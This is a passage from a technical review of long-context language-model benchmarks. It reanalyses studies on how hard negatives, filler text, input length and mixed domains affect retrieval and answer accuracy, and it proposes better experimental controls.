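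Models may do worse over longer distances partly because of how they represent position. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates the numbers representing each token by angles proportional to its position. The attention between two tokens then depends on both their content and how far apart they are. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that distance alone can reverse an attention preference. In their illustration, a token for "country" gives a higher score to "France" than to "chair" at one distance and a lower score at another. The fast-rotating components cause these reversals, but a model also needs them to tell neighbouring positions apart. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given preference cannot avoid both problems beyond some length. Across 49 test settings, reversals were the main problem for reasoning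 tasks, and poor resolution of neighbouring positions was the main problem for retrieval tasks.

This supports the view that length can hurt performance without distractors, particularly in reasoning. Length doesn't explain the 46 points, though, because the evidence was equally far from the question in Liu's visible and masked inputs. The inputs differed in whether the model could attend to ordinary text in between.

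The two studies also tested different skills. Liu's question only requires copying a number, while Du and colleagues' problems require some reasoning. Liu reproduced their result on multiple-choice questions, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 11 to 18 points with 7,500 or more hidden tokens. At 4,096 tokens, a smaller Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the same text hidden and 36.0% with blank spaces. This order matches the retrieval results, but Liu did not test visible filler on multiple-choice questions at greater lengths. Du and colleagues did test visible text, using essays, and their models' accuracy fell sharply. Llama's accuracy at adding three variables started at 96% and fell 59 points within 7,000 tokens.

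Unrelated text therefore seems to reduce accuracy only a little when a model just has to find a fact, and considerably more when a small model has to reason from what it finds. There is little evidence on recent models. *GraphNIAH* tests reasoning over facts from real-world graphs at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 64% and 60% at these lengths, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a true loss of 11 points. The benchmark also compares kinds of unrelated filler, including essays, code and Wikipedia articles. Gemini scored 88% with essays and 72% with code, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

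A matched control made of ordinary documents includes any harm from the length or the content of unrelated text, so a test builder doesn't have to separate the two. It also resembles the inputs people actually use. Masks and blank spaces are poor controls because models rarely receive such inputs, so the score also includes the effect of the unusual format.

### Competition or unanswerable questions

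Liu also claims that competing sentences sharply reduce accuracy. At lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least 96% with neutral filler but only 11% to 21% with competing sentences.

Each competing sentence names an object chosen at random from a list of 51 nouns. A text of 32,000 tokens holds roughly 2,600 such sentences, so each noun appears about 50 times, with a different code each time. As in the secret-code test by Ghaffari and colleagues, nothing marks one of the river's codes as the right one, so collision testing would label the others as conflicts and discard the question.

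We can estimate how much of the loss comes from rival codes in the filler. Liu measures loss as log(p_short/p), where p_short is the probability the model gives the right code without filler and p is the probability with filler. A loss of 0.69 means that the probability halved. If a model found every sentence about the river and divided its probability evenly among the codes, the right code would get 1/(n + 1) with n rivals, so the loss would be log(n + 1). The table compares this with the median loss Liu measured, using rival counts scaled from the reported average of 50.5 at the greatest length.

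| Input length | Rival codes for the river | Loss of an even guess | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 13 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 16,000 | 25 | 3.3 | 3.94 |
| 24,000 | 38 | 3.7 | 4.03 |
| 32,000 | 51 | 3.9 | 4.76 |

An even guess among the codes accounts for 83% to 93% of the loss. The rest could come from the model putting too much probability on one code, which this measure penalises. The model was right 11% to 21% of the time, while an even guess would be right only 2% to 7% of the time, so something in the inputs must have favoured the gold sentence. Still, most of the measured loss comes from questions that had no defensible answer.

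Liu separates inputs with and without a rival code. Up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a rival and 25% to 52% with at least one. The paper claims that a single rival multiplies the loss by 9 to 110, but these ratios are large mostly because the loss without rivals was close to zero, as low as 0.02 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival, so all the results for competing sentences at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens come from inputs that a collision test would have rejected.

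Liu's data suggest that, without conflicts, sentences sharing only the form of the evidence hardly matter. Adding as many as five of them with other nouns explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss. In the template comparison by Ghaffari and colleagues, however, records in the same format were the only ones that significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because Liu's inputs without conflicts were mostly about 512 tokens long, with some 40 competing sentences against 299 in the template comparison, and Claude's drop in accuracy there came from only four wrong answers. Repeating Liu's experiment at 32,000 tokens, with about 2,600 different nouns instead of 51, would show whether many same-format sentences do harm without any conflicts.

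### Attention as a predictor

Liu also looked inside the models for a measure of competition. If s* is the attention score of the evidence and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the share of attention on the evidence is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

A thousand unrelated tokens with low scores add little to the denominator, but a few near-copies of the evidence can halve the fraction. For each model, Liu chose the eight attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention) that focused most on the evidence in the short input. The measured a* is the average share of attention these heads gave the evidence just before the model answered.

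Attention predicted failure much better than length did in 126,473 trials on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until a* dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

The attention measure a* mainly predicted conflicts. When a text gives several codes for the river, a model that reads it properly should spread its attention over all of them, so a low a* does not indicate poor reading. In the inputs without rival codes, which a sound test would keep, a* explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, though the losses there were too small to vary much. Liu also notes that the study measured attention without changing it, so the link may not be causal. The measure could still help separate evidence access from evidence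 use. If a* is high and the answer is wrong, the model probably found the passage but used it badly. Measuring a* requires a model with open weights.

### Removing filler instead of adding it

Some studies try to separate the two effects by shortening a long input and checking whether the score improves. A common method is to cut out the middle. Arjmandi compared this with what he calls distractor-aware truncation, which removes only text that isn't needed for the answer.

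Separating the effect of distractors from the effect of length requires knowing which parts of the input matter. In BABILong, which scatters short facts such as a person's movements between rooms through the text of old books, a program finds the facts by their fixed wording. In GraphWalks, the program keeps the links that the search can reach, and in MRCR it keeps all the identical requests with their replies. Arjmandi checked the GraphWalks rule on all 550 problems of that type and reproduced the correct answer every time.

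The table shows the change in score, in points, after cutting the input to a quarter of its length.

| Model | BABILong, middle cut | BABILong, filler cut | GraphWalks, middle cut | GraphWalks, filler cut | MRCR, middle cut | MRCR, filler cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.8 | +8.3 | −35.2 | +8.3 | −8.8 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.5 | +10.4 | −42.7 | 0.0 | −65.5 | −11.2 |
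| Claude Opus 4.7 | −43.3 | +0.8 | −40.7 | −4.1 | −56.5 | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −61.3 | +1.7 | −39.7 | +4.0 | – | – |

Cutting the middle out of the inputs lowered every score because it usually removed information needed for the answer. All the facts remained in fewer than 1% of the BABILong inputs, the gold answer in 26% of the GraphWalks inputs, and the right reply in 26% of the MRCR inputs. A study that used this method would wrongly attribute the lower scores to length and conclude that models need long inputs.

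Removing only filler made much less difference. The gains for Haiku and Sonnet on BABILong were statistically significant, and so was Sonnet's loss on MRCR. Arjmandi attributes that loss to links between turns that his rule did not preserve. The other changes in the filler-cut columns could be chance. Opus scored about 72% on BABILong with or without the filler. Arjmandi describes it as at a ceiling, but it still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Removing three quarters of the input didn't help, so length and filler can't have caused many of those errors. The model must have had trouble with the facts themselves.

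GraphWalks has a similar plateau. With the full input, Sonnet and Opus both scored 70% and GPT-5.5 scored 66% to 67%. With a quarter of the input, all three still scored between 66% and 70%. Scores this similar across models and lengths could mean that some problems are faulty or that the scoring rule rejects some correct answers. Checking whether the models fail the same problems would help test this.

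Removing filler doesn't fully separate the two effects, because it also shortens the input. A gain such as Haiku's 8.3 points on BABILong could come from fewer distractions or fewer tokens. On MRCR, removing filler also leaves in the hardest distractors. In the tapir example, it would remove the short story and the poem about frogs but keep all four poems about tapirs, so the model would still have to count them. To find out which effect matters, a builder can replace the removed passages with the same amount of unrelated text. The gain came from removing those passages if it survives the replacement, and from shortening the input if it disappears.

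## Deciding how many distractors to add

A matched control shows how one set of hard negatives affects a score, but the builder still has to choose the size of the set. In experiments that vary the number of hard negatives, the first few usually do much more harm than later ones, so the harm measured at one size can't be scaled proportionally to predict the harm at another. Tests with ten and with a thousand hard negatives can therefore give very different impressions of the same model.

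### Most of the loss comes early

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Muhan Gao, Zih-Ching Chen and Kuan-Hao Huang kept the input length fixed and varied the share of hard negatives. They took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which mostly need one fact, and from HotpotQA, which needs several. Each input contained the gold evidence and enough distractor passages of 100 to 150 tokens to reach a set length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Hard negatives made up 0% to 100% of the distractors, in 12 steps. BM25 retrieved them from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini removed any that contained the answer. The remaining distractors were filler, either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue."

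The researchers shuffled the passages and tested four open models on 200 questions per setting. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly at 128,000 tokens with the repeated filler.

| Share of hard negatives | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5 | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 35.0 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
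| 5% | 30.0 | 76.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 29.0 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 29.5 | 66.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 |
| 100% | 23.0 | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |
| Drop ratio | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The drop ratio in the last row is the fraction of the total loss that occurs in the first 10% of hard negatives:

(accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If accuracy fell in a straight line, the ratio would be 0.1. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 14.5/25, or 0.58, so more than half of the loss came from the first tenth of the range. (The researchers attribute the 0.58 to Qwen2.5-7B, but their results give that model 0.63.) The ratio is unreliable when the total loss is small. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.5 points in total but gained half a point over the first tenth, which makes the ratio negative.

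### How a few passages can take most of the attention

Gao and colleagues explain the curve by how a model divides its attention among the earlier tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The model converts its current position into a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier token into a list called a key. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token a score, which is high when query and key match. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention, as in the formula for a*. A token's weight is the exponential of its score, and its share is that weight divided by the sum of the weights. Small differences in score therefore have a large effect on the shares, since each extra point multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7.

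Gao and colleagues illustrate this with 100 distractors, treating each passage as one item. The gold passage scores 9, a hard distractor 8 and an easy one 1, so their weights are about 8,103, 2,981 and 2.7. A hard distractor therefore has 37% of the gold passage's weight, and an easy one has 0.03%.

| Hard distractors out of 100 | Total weight of all passages | Attention on the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
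| 0 | 8,375 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 11,353 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 17,310 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 38,157 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 97,722 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 306,199 | 0.03 |

Ten hard distractors cause 80% of the loss that a hundred cause. For the general case, suppose there are n distractors of which a share p is hard, and let the gold passage outscore the hard ones by Δₕ and the easy ones by Δₑ. Dividing everything by the gold passage's weight gives

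attention on gold = 1 / (1 + n(1 − p)·exp(−Δₑ) + np·exp(−Δₕ))

Each time a hard distractor replaces an easy one, the denominator increases by the same amount. The attention drops sharply while the denominator is small, because that amount is a large fraction of it, and hardly changes once the denominator is large.

To find out whether real models have such score gaps, the researchers examined the 1% to 2% of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that focus most on the gold passage. They chose the heads using 50 questions and measured the scores on another 150. The gold passage outscored hard negatives by about 2 to 3 points and the repeated filler by about 7 to 10. The average difference between these two margins was 5.83, so a hard token had about 340 times the weight of a filler token. By the formula above, a margin of 2 to 3 means that between 7 and 20 hard passages would halve the attention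 on the gold passage.

The researchers did not report margins for random Wikipedia passages, which probably compete more strongly than sentences about grass. They also tried to counteract the effect by dividing all scores by 0.9, which widens every margin and should direct more attention to the gold passage. Accuracy fell at every share of hard negatives. They attribute this to the model having learned to work with unmodified scores, which is plausible but leaves the causal part of the explanation untested. Liu's measurements, in which attention on the evidence predicted errors much better than length did, don't test it either.

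### Number matters more than share

The formula also suggests measuring the number of hard distractors, np, instead of their share. When the filler has little weight, the attention on the gold passage depends almost entirely on np. In the example above, ten hard distractors out of 100 leave the gold passage 0.21 of the attention, and ten out of 1,000 leave it 0.20.

Gao and colleagues miss this because their version of the formula counts tokens but leaves out the gold passage's length, which makes the distractors' weight more than 100 times too large relative to the gold passage. The curve keeps its general shape but seems to depend only on the share.

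Their results allow a direct test. With passages of about 125 tokens, 10% of the distractors is about 3 passages in a 4,000-token input and about 105 in a 128,000-token input. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the repeated filler, averaged over the four question sets from the published scores.

| Input length in tokens | No hard negatives | 10% hard | About 10 to 13 hard passages | About 105 hard passages |
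|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 85.5 | – |
| 8,000 | 92.4 | 87.5 | 86.5 | – |
| 16,000 | 91.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 78.9 |
| 32,000 | 89.5 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 77.1 |
| 64,000 | 89.9 | 78.9 | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| 128,000 | 86.3 | 70.5 | 82.6 | 70.5 |

With the share of hard passages fixed at 10%, accuracy varies by almost 19 points across input lengths. With about 10 to 13 hard passages at each length, it varies by only 4, although the longest input is 32 times as long as the shortest. The drop ratio also changes with length when the share is fixed. Averaged over the same four sets, it rises from 0.29 at 4,000 tokens to 0.76 at 128,000, mostly because the "first tenth" contains 32 times as many hard passages in the longer input.

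Counting passages also changes the practical meaning of the first drop. At 128,000 tokens, the first ten or so hard passages lower the score by about 4 points, the next 95 by 12, and the remaining 940 by 5. The harm per passage declines steeply, but the first drop comes from about 13,000 tokens of misleading text, which is more than many retrieval systems pass to a model.

The levelling-off at high doses may also have causes other than attention. Qwen3-Next-80B still answered 87% of the TriviaQA questions when every distractor was hard, probably in part because it already knew many of the answers. Missed false negatives would have a similar effect. If one in every 1,000 passages that GPT-4o-mini passed as distractors actually contained the answer, about 10% of questions would have at least one such passage at a dose of 105 hard passages, and about 65% at a dose of 1,050. These extra copies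 of the answer would offset some of the harm from the extra distractors.

The order in which distractors are added could also change the shape of the curve. BM25's top results resemble the question more than its thousandth result does, so if small sets of distractors came from the top of the ranking, the first passages added would be the hardest. The researchers say only that they sampled the distractors, not where in the ranking the small sets came from.

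### Removing distractors again

Many retrieval systems filter out misleading passages before the model reads them. Gao and colleagues tested how much this helps, starting from inputs of about 131,000 tokens. One arm began with 80% hard negatives and 20% random passages, and they removed only hard negatives, about 20,000 tokens at a time, until 27,000 tokens remained. The other arm began with 20% hard negatives, and they removed only random passages.

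As the input shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, the two arms gained about equally. With further shortening, the arm that removed hard negatives did better, as the share of hard negatives in its input fell from 44% to 3%. The researchers concluded that nearly all the earlier gains came from the shorter input, and that filtering out hard negatives helps only when almost none are left. Cutting that arm's hard-negative passages from about 800 to about 165 brought little benefit beyond the shortening, and the advantage appeared when about six were left.

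In a second experiment, they shortened inputs while keeping the share of hard negatives at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts at all three shares, which they took as further evidence that length was responsible. However, shortening an input at a fixed share also removes hard negatives. At a 20% share, cutting the input from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens reduces the number of hard negatives from about 210 to about 43.

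The published scores let us separate the two changes. The table again shows Llama-3.1-8B's average score with repeated filler across the four question sets.

| Input length in tokens | About 52 hard passages | About 210 hard passages |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78.4 | 75.1 |
| 128,000 | 75.1 | 69.5 |

Shortening the input from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens while keeping the share at 20% gains 8.9 points (bottom right to top left of this table). Shortening the input without removing hard negatives gains 5.6 points, and then removing hard negatives adds 3.3. In the opposite order, removing hard negatives gains 5.6 points and then shortening the input adds 3.3. So, averaged over the two orders, each change accounts for roughly half of the improvement that the researchers attribute to length.

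The arm that removed only random passages comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because it kept about 210 hard negatives throughout. But the gain may not come from length alone, since random passages do some harm beyond making the context longer. With no hard negatives at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with the repeated filler and 49% with random Wikipedia passages. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% with the filler and 42.5% with the random passages.

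Ghaffari and colleagues ran a filtering experiment on a stronger model, GPT-4.1, with 100 HotpotQA questions. Each input had the two gold paragraphs, the question's eight original distractors, and enough paragraphs from other questions to reach between 4,000 and 512,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 68% up to 32,000 tokens and fell to 57% at 512,000, so adding thousands of mostly unrelated paragraphs lowered it by about 9 points.

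Keeping only BM25's top 16 paragraphs made little difference overall, partly because at the longest length the filter lost at least one gold paragraph for 21% of the questions. On the questions where it kept both, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 70.9%. Keeping 192 paragraphs raised accuracy over all 100 questions from 57% to 64%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0 to 14 points. A BM25 filter, like the arm that removed only random passages, leaves in the distractors that most resemble the question. These results therefore show the benefit of removing easy text, but give little evidence of how many hard distractors a model can tolerate.

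### A bound on how fast the evidence must pull ahead

Ghaffari and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens as the number of distractors, N, grows. They model a single attention step with these assumptions:

- The evidence is one item, and its score is never higher than γ.
- The distractors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
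- If the attention on the evidence falls below a threshold ρ, the model answers correctly at most a fraction a₀ of the time, for example by guessing.

Softmax includes a temperature τ, which divides every score. If any distractor's score reaches b = γ + τ·log((1 − ρ)/ρ), that distractor alone pushes the attention on the evidence down to ρ or lower. The probability that one distractor stays below b is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all N do is Φ(b/σ) multiplied by itself N times, so

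accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀)·Φ(b/σ)ᴺ

Suppose b is three standard deviations above the average distractor. Each distractor has about a 0.13% chance of reaching b, so the chance that none does is 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. To keep accuracy from falling to a₀, the evidence's advantage γ has to grow at least as fast as σ√(2 log N), which is 3.0σ for 100 distractors, 3.7σ for 1,000 and 4.3σ for 10,000. Increasing the number of distractors a hundredfold therefore raises this value by only about 40%.

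This growth rate depends on the bell curve, in which very few distractors score close to the evidence. If all of them scored the same distance below it, their weights would add up, and the distance would have to grow like log N to keep the attention constant. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found that log N is the critical factor for rescaling attention scores in a simplified model. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, compare proposed factors ranging from the square root of log N to the square of log N, and show that the right one depends on how many competitors score close to the top. A builder therefore can't calculate how many distractors are enough without measuring the actual passages.

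Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions in two small open models. The distractors' scores did not follow a normal distribution, and with 100 sentences they were not independent. The highest distractor score was still within 7% of the predicted √(2 log N) on average in Llama-3-8B, but in Gemma-3-4B with 50 sentences it was 4.18, compared with a predicted 2.80. Gemma still answered all 30 test questions correctly, so the distractors' scores alone did not cause errors.

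Researchers tested the predicted decline by hiding a fact and several similar decoys in the text of a novel and asking GPT-4o for the fact. It was right in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 trials at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 is roughly 49% to 94%. If length had no effect, there would still be about a 15% chance that all six errors fell in the 30 longer trials.

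The test also varied the wrong quantity. N was the number of sentences in the novel, but the theorem is mainly about the number of decoys. The fitted curve levels off at 78%. The researchers treat this as the chance floor, but guessing among several candidates would score much lower.

A third experiment varied the number of decoys. Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code in one sentence placed among 50 others. Between 0 and 50 of the others were decoys, identical to the correct sentence except for the code. There were 15 trials for each number of decoys. The last row shows how often a random guess among the codes would be right.

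| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random guess (%) | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

As in their earlier secret-code test, nothing marks one code as the right one, so these decoys are conflicts and the model's accuracy is close to chance. The curve still has the "first drop of ink" shape, a steep fall and then a plateau. A test builder who finds this shape should rule out conflicts before attributing it to interference. Gao and colleagues' filter removed passages that contained the right answer but not passages that supported a different one, so conflicts could explain some of their early drop.

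### Choosing the doses

Even one hard negative can lower scores substantially. In *Lost in the Noise*, adding one generated hard negative to each problem lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over 11 test sets by 38.3%, compared with 9.0% for a random document. That average is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight, and the ordinary average fell by 29%. The loss ranged from 1.6 points on one question-answering set to 51 on another, so a test builder can't assume that a number of distractors that is harmless for one kind of question will be harmless for another.

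Measuring several doses is safer, most of them small, such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 hard passages. Steps that roughly double suit a curve that flattens early, and one like Wang and Sun's, in which each doubling of outdated values lowered the score by about the same number of points. At each dose, the hard passages should replace random ones of the same length so that the input doesn't grow. Larger doses should include all the passages from the smaller ones, plus new ones from the same part of the retriever's ranking. Repeating the series at a second input length shows whether the results depend on the number of hard passages or their share of the input.

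Measuring the effect of a few distractors also takes many questions. With 200 questions and accuracy around 85%, the difference between two independent scores has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 4-point drop that the first ten hard passages caused in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. With 800 questions, the margin is about 3.5 points. Using the same questions for every number of distractors usually narrows it further.

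If the test must produce a single score, the best number of hard negatives depends on its purpose. To predict how a model will do in a system that retrieves 20 documents, the builder should use at most 19. To compare strong models, a larger number may work better. On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B led Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with no hard negatives, 12 points with about 105 (10% of the distractors) and 15.5 points when every distractor was hard. Most of the increase had appeared by 10%, and adding more hard negatives makes it more likely that some false negatives will be missed.

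The published result should include the number of hard passages, their length in tokens and the total input length, so that readers can calculate the share of the input they take up. A percentage alone, such as "10% hard negatives", could mean three passages or a hundred.

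## Mixing domains in one input

Most of the distractors discussed so far share the question's subject, but real collections also hold a great deal of text on other subjects. A company's shared drive may hold payroll records, contracts and marketing plans, and an assistant that remembers past conversations may hold its user's tax questions and notes on a knee injury. Some test builders therefore mix documents from unrelated fields, or domains, into one input. They expect this to make the test more realistic, and also harder because the model has to work out which field a question belongs to before it can pick the right passage.

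Mixing could also make a test easier, because Alex's pay record is easier to spot among medical abstracts than among other people's pay records. The effect depends on whether documents from other fields supplement or replace the other people's pay records, and on whether those documents share words or a format with the evidence.

### How EverMemBench-S mixes its domains

Lin and colleagues sorted the documents behind EverMemBench-S into eight broad domains and assigned each of the 483 questions to the domain of its gold documents. They then built a series of increasingly large corpora and used the same questions with each one, so that any change in the score comes from the corpus, not the questions.

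The series starts with eight separate corpora of 64,000 tokens, each containing all the gold documents for one domain's questions. At 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, each corpus also includes documents from the other seven. At 512,000 tokens, the eight original corpora merge into one that all the questions share. Larger corpora add random documents from the rest of the collection, up to its full 326 million tokens.

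They tested retrievers at every size with the benchmark's two measures: the share of gold documents that appear in the top ten, and whether all of them do. The second measure covers only questions with more than one gold document. If the top ten for the Alex question include the salary record but not the consulting record, that question scores 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the second. If the top ten for another question include both of its gold documents, that question scores 1 on both measures, and the averages for the two questions are 0.75 and 0.5.

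Language models received the whole corpus as input when it fit in their context window. An LLM judge, Grok-4, scored their answers from 0 to 5. The table shows results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B (the best embedding model on these two measures), BM25, and Gemini 3 Pro (the language model with the best answers).

| Tokens | Contents | Qwen, share found | Qwen, all found | BM25, share found | Gemini answers |
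|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | One domain | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.687 | 3.55 |
| 256,000 | The same, plus text from the other seven | 0.93 | – | 0.64 | 3.45 |
| 512,000 | All eight domains | 0.928 | 0.788 | 0.616 | – |
| 1 million | The same, plus random documents | 0.92 | – | 0.60 | 3.28 |
| 30 million | The same, plus more random documents | 0.831 | 0.585 | 0.461 | – |
| 326 million | The full collection | 0.682 | 0.304 | 0.327 | – |

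### Mixing did little, and growth did a lot

Only the first part of the series tests mixing alone. Between 64,000 and 512,000 tokens, the text from the question's own domain stays the same, and text from the other seven domains is added until it makes up seven eighths of the corpus. The share of gold documents that Qwen found hardly changed, and the shares for the other six embedding models fell by 0.9 to 2.1 points. Documents from other fields evidently did little to hurt retrieval.

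BM25 lost 7.1 points, perhaps because other fields use the same words in different senses, such as "cell" in biology and in telephony. Mixing can also change the weights BM25 gives to words. A word's weight is roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If 16 of 32 medical documents contain "patient" and one contains "warfarin", a blood thinner, the weights are log 2 and log 32, so "warfarin" counts five times as much. After the builder adds 224 documents from other fields that contain neither word, the weights are log 16 and log 256, so "warfarin" counts only twice as much. General medical words then count for more relative to the word that identifies the right document.

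The large losses came after 512,000 tokens. Every embedding model lost 24 to 26 points between that size and the full collection. This step also adds many documents from the question's own domain, because the collection covers all eight domains. If the domains are about equal in size (Lin and colleagues don't give their sizes), same-domain text grows from 64,000 tokens to about 41 million. Adding the first seven domains had little effect, so this growth is the likelier cause of the fall.

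The measure that requires all the gold documents fell much further, from 0.800 to 0.304. If a question has two gold documents and the retriever finds each independently with probability p, it finds both with probability p². A fall in p from about 0.89 to 0.55 would take p² from about 0.80 to 0.30. The widening gap between the two measures therefore need not mean that questions with several gold documents are especially fragile, as Lin and colleagues conclude.

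Reranking, in which a second model re-sorts the retriever's first results, also helped only in large corpora. It raised Qwen's share of gold documents from 0.682 to 0.745 at 326 million tokens but lowered it from 0.930 to 0.913 at 64,000.

Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 0.27 points out of 5 as the input grew from 64,000 to a million tokens. The added length could explain the whole drop. The model was already 1.45 points short of full marks at 64,000 tokens, and without a run on the gold documents alone, nobody can tell whether distractors caused any of that shortfall.

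There may also have been few hard negatives in these inputs. Lin and colleagues say the 64,000-token corpora contained the gold documents, but don't mention adding the hard negatives that collision testing had identified. If the hard negatives stayed in the larger collection, each had only about a 1-in-670 chance of being drawn into the million-token corpus. The distractors in the language models' inputs would then have been mostly random text and gold documents for other questions, and the hard negatives would have affected only the retrievers, at the largest corpus sizes.

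### Claims that need a different experiment

Lin and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is telling similar documents apart rather than length, and that systems lose evidence as interference grows "even when context length is held constant". But their experiment never holds length constant, since each corpus in the series is longer than the one before.

They also claim that the search becomes more mixed as the corpus grows. Their evidence is the number of source datasets represented in the top ten results, but the average over the questions hardly changes, from 3.93 at 512,000 tokens to 3.92 at 326 million. Even a rise would not necessarily have meant more mixing of domains, because datasets are not the same as domains.

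A third problem is that the reported results can't separate evidence access from evidence use, which is the benchmark's main purpose. The paper describes a way to measure access for language models, in which each document carries an ID number and the model lists the IDs of the documents it identifies as relevant, but it reports no results from this test. It measures access only for retrievers and answers only for language models, so readers can't compare the two for any single system. The results also can't show that models with near-perfect scores on plain needle tests lose track of the evidence on this benchmark, because the paper doesn't report whether those models found it.

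The missing experiment would fix the length at, for example, 512,000 tokens and vary how much of the text comes from the question's own domain. Ghaffari and colleagues ran a smaller version in their template comparison, using 20,000 tokens. Neither unrelated notes nor facts from the gold record's own fictional world caused any errors. Sharing a domain was therefore not enough to mislead the models, but a small effect cannot be detected when scores are perfect, and that length is short by current standards.

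### Needles that match their haystack

If mixing domains can make the right passage stand out, a needle should be easier to find in a haystack about something else. Chroma tested this with two haystacks, one of Paul Graham's essays and one of research papers. It grouped sentences by meaning to find a common theme within each haystack, which was writing advice in the essays and information retrieval in the papers. It then wrote eight needles on each theme and put both sets into both haystacks.

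To measure how well a needle blended in, they used five embedding models to find the five passages in the haystack closest to it in meaning, and averaged those passages' cosine similarities to the needle. The table shows that needles resembled their own haystack much more than the other one.

| Haystack | Similarity of essay needles | Similarity of research needles | Which needles models found more easily |
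|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's essays | 0.529 | 0.368 | Research needles |
| Research papers | 0.394 | 0.654 | Almost no difference |

Chroma concluded that the effect of blending in is not uniform, and that two topics are too few to generalise from. But a uniform effect could produce the same results if the research needles were easier to find in any haystack. Suppose that, other things being equal, research needles score e points higher than essay needles, and needles that stand out score s points higher than needles that blend in. The research needles then lead by e + s among the essays, where they stand out, and by e − s among the papers, where the essay needles stand out. If e and s are about equal, the lead is large among the essays and close to zero among the papers.

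The research needles may have been easier. Their similarity to their questions ranged from 0.521 to 0.829, against 0.445 to 0.775 for the essay needles, and Chroma found that performance fell less in long inputs when the needle was more similar to the question. A builder can avoid this problem by first checking that the two haystacks are equally hard for a needle that belongs to neither, and then comparing each needle's results only with its own results in the other haystack.

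Chroma also shuffled the sentences of each haystack, which keeps the topic, words and length but destroys the flow of the argument. Averaged over the different needles and haystacks, all 18 models did better with the shuffled text, although one might expect a needle to be more noticeable in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the text. Chroma does not explain this result. *Semantic Masking in a Needle-in-a-haystack Test* calls the interference from coherent surrounding text "semantic masking" and reports that it affects models more than length does.

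The shuffling result matters when assembling an input from several domains. A mixture of short excerpts from many fields flows less well than a few long documents from one field, so if a model does better on the mixture, the cause could be the broken flow instead of the change of subject. Using whole documents of similar length in both inputs removes that difference.

### Other domains that share the question's words

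The domains in EverMemBench-S differ in vocabulary as well as subject. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests what happens when text from another domain uses the question's words. The benchmark has 1,717 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, in five domains that include fitness coaching, personal finance and mental wellness. A typical question asks for one plan or summary that draws on several conversations.

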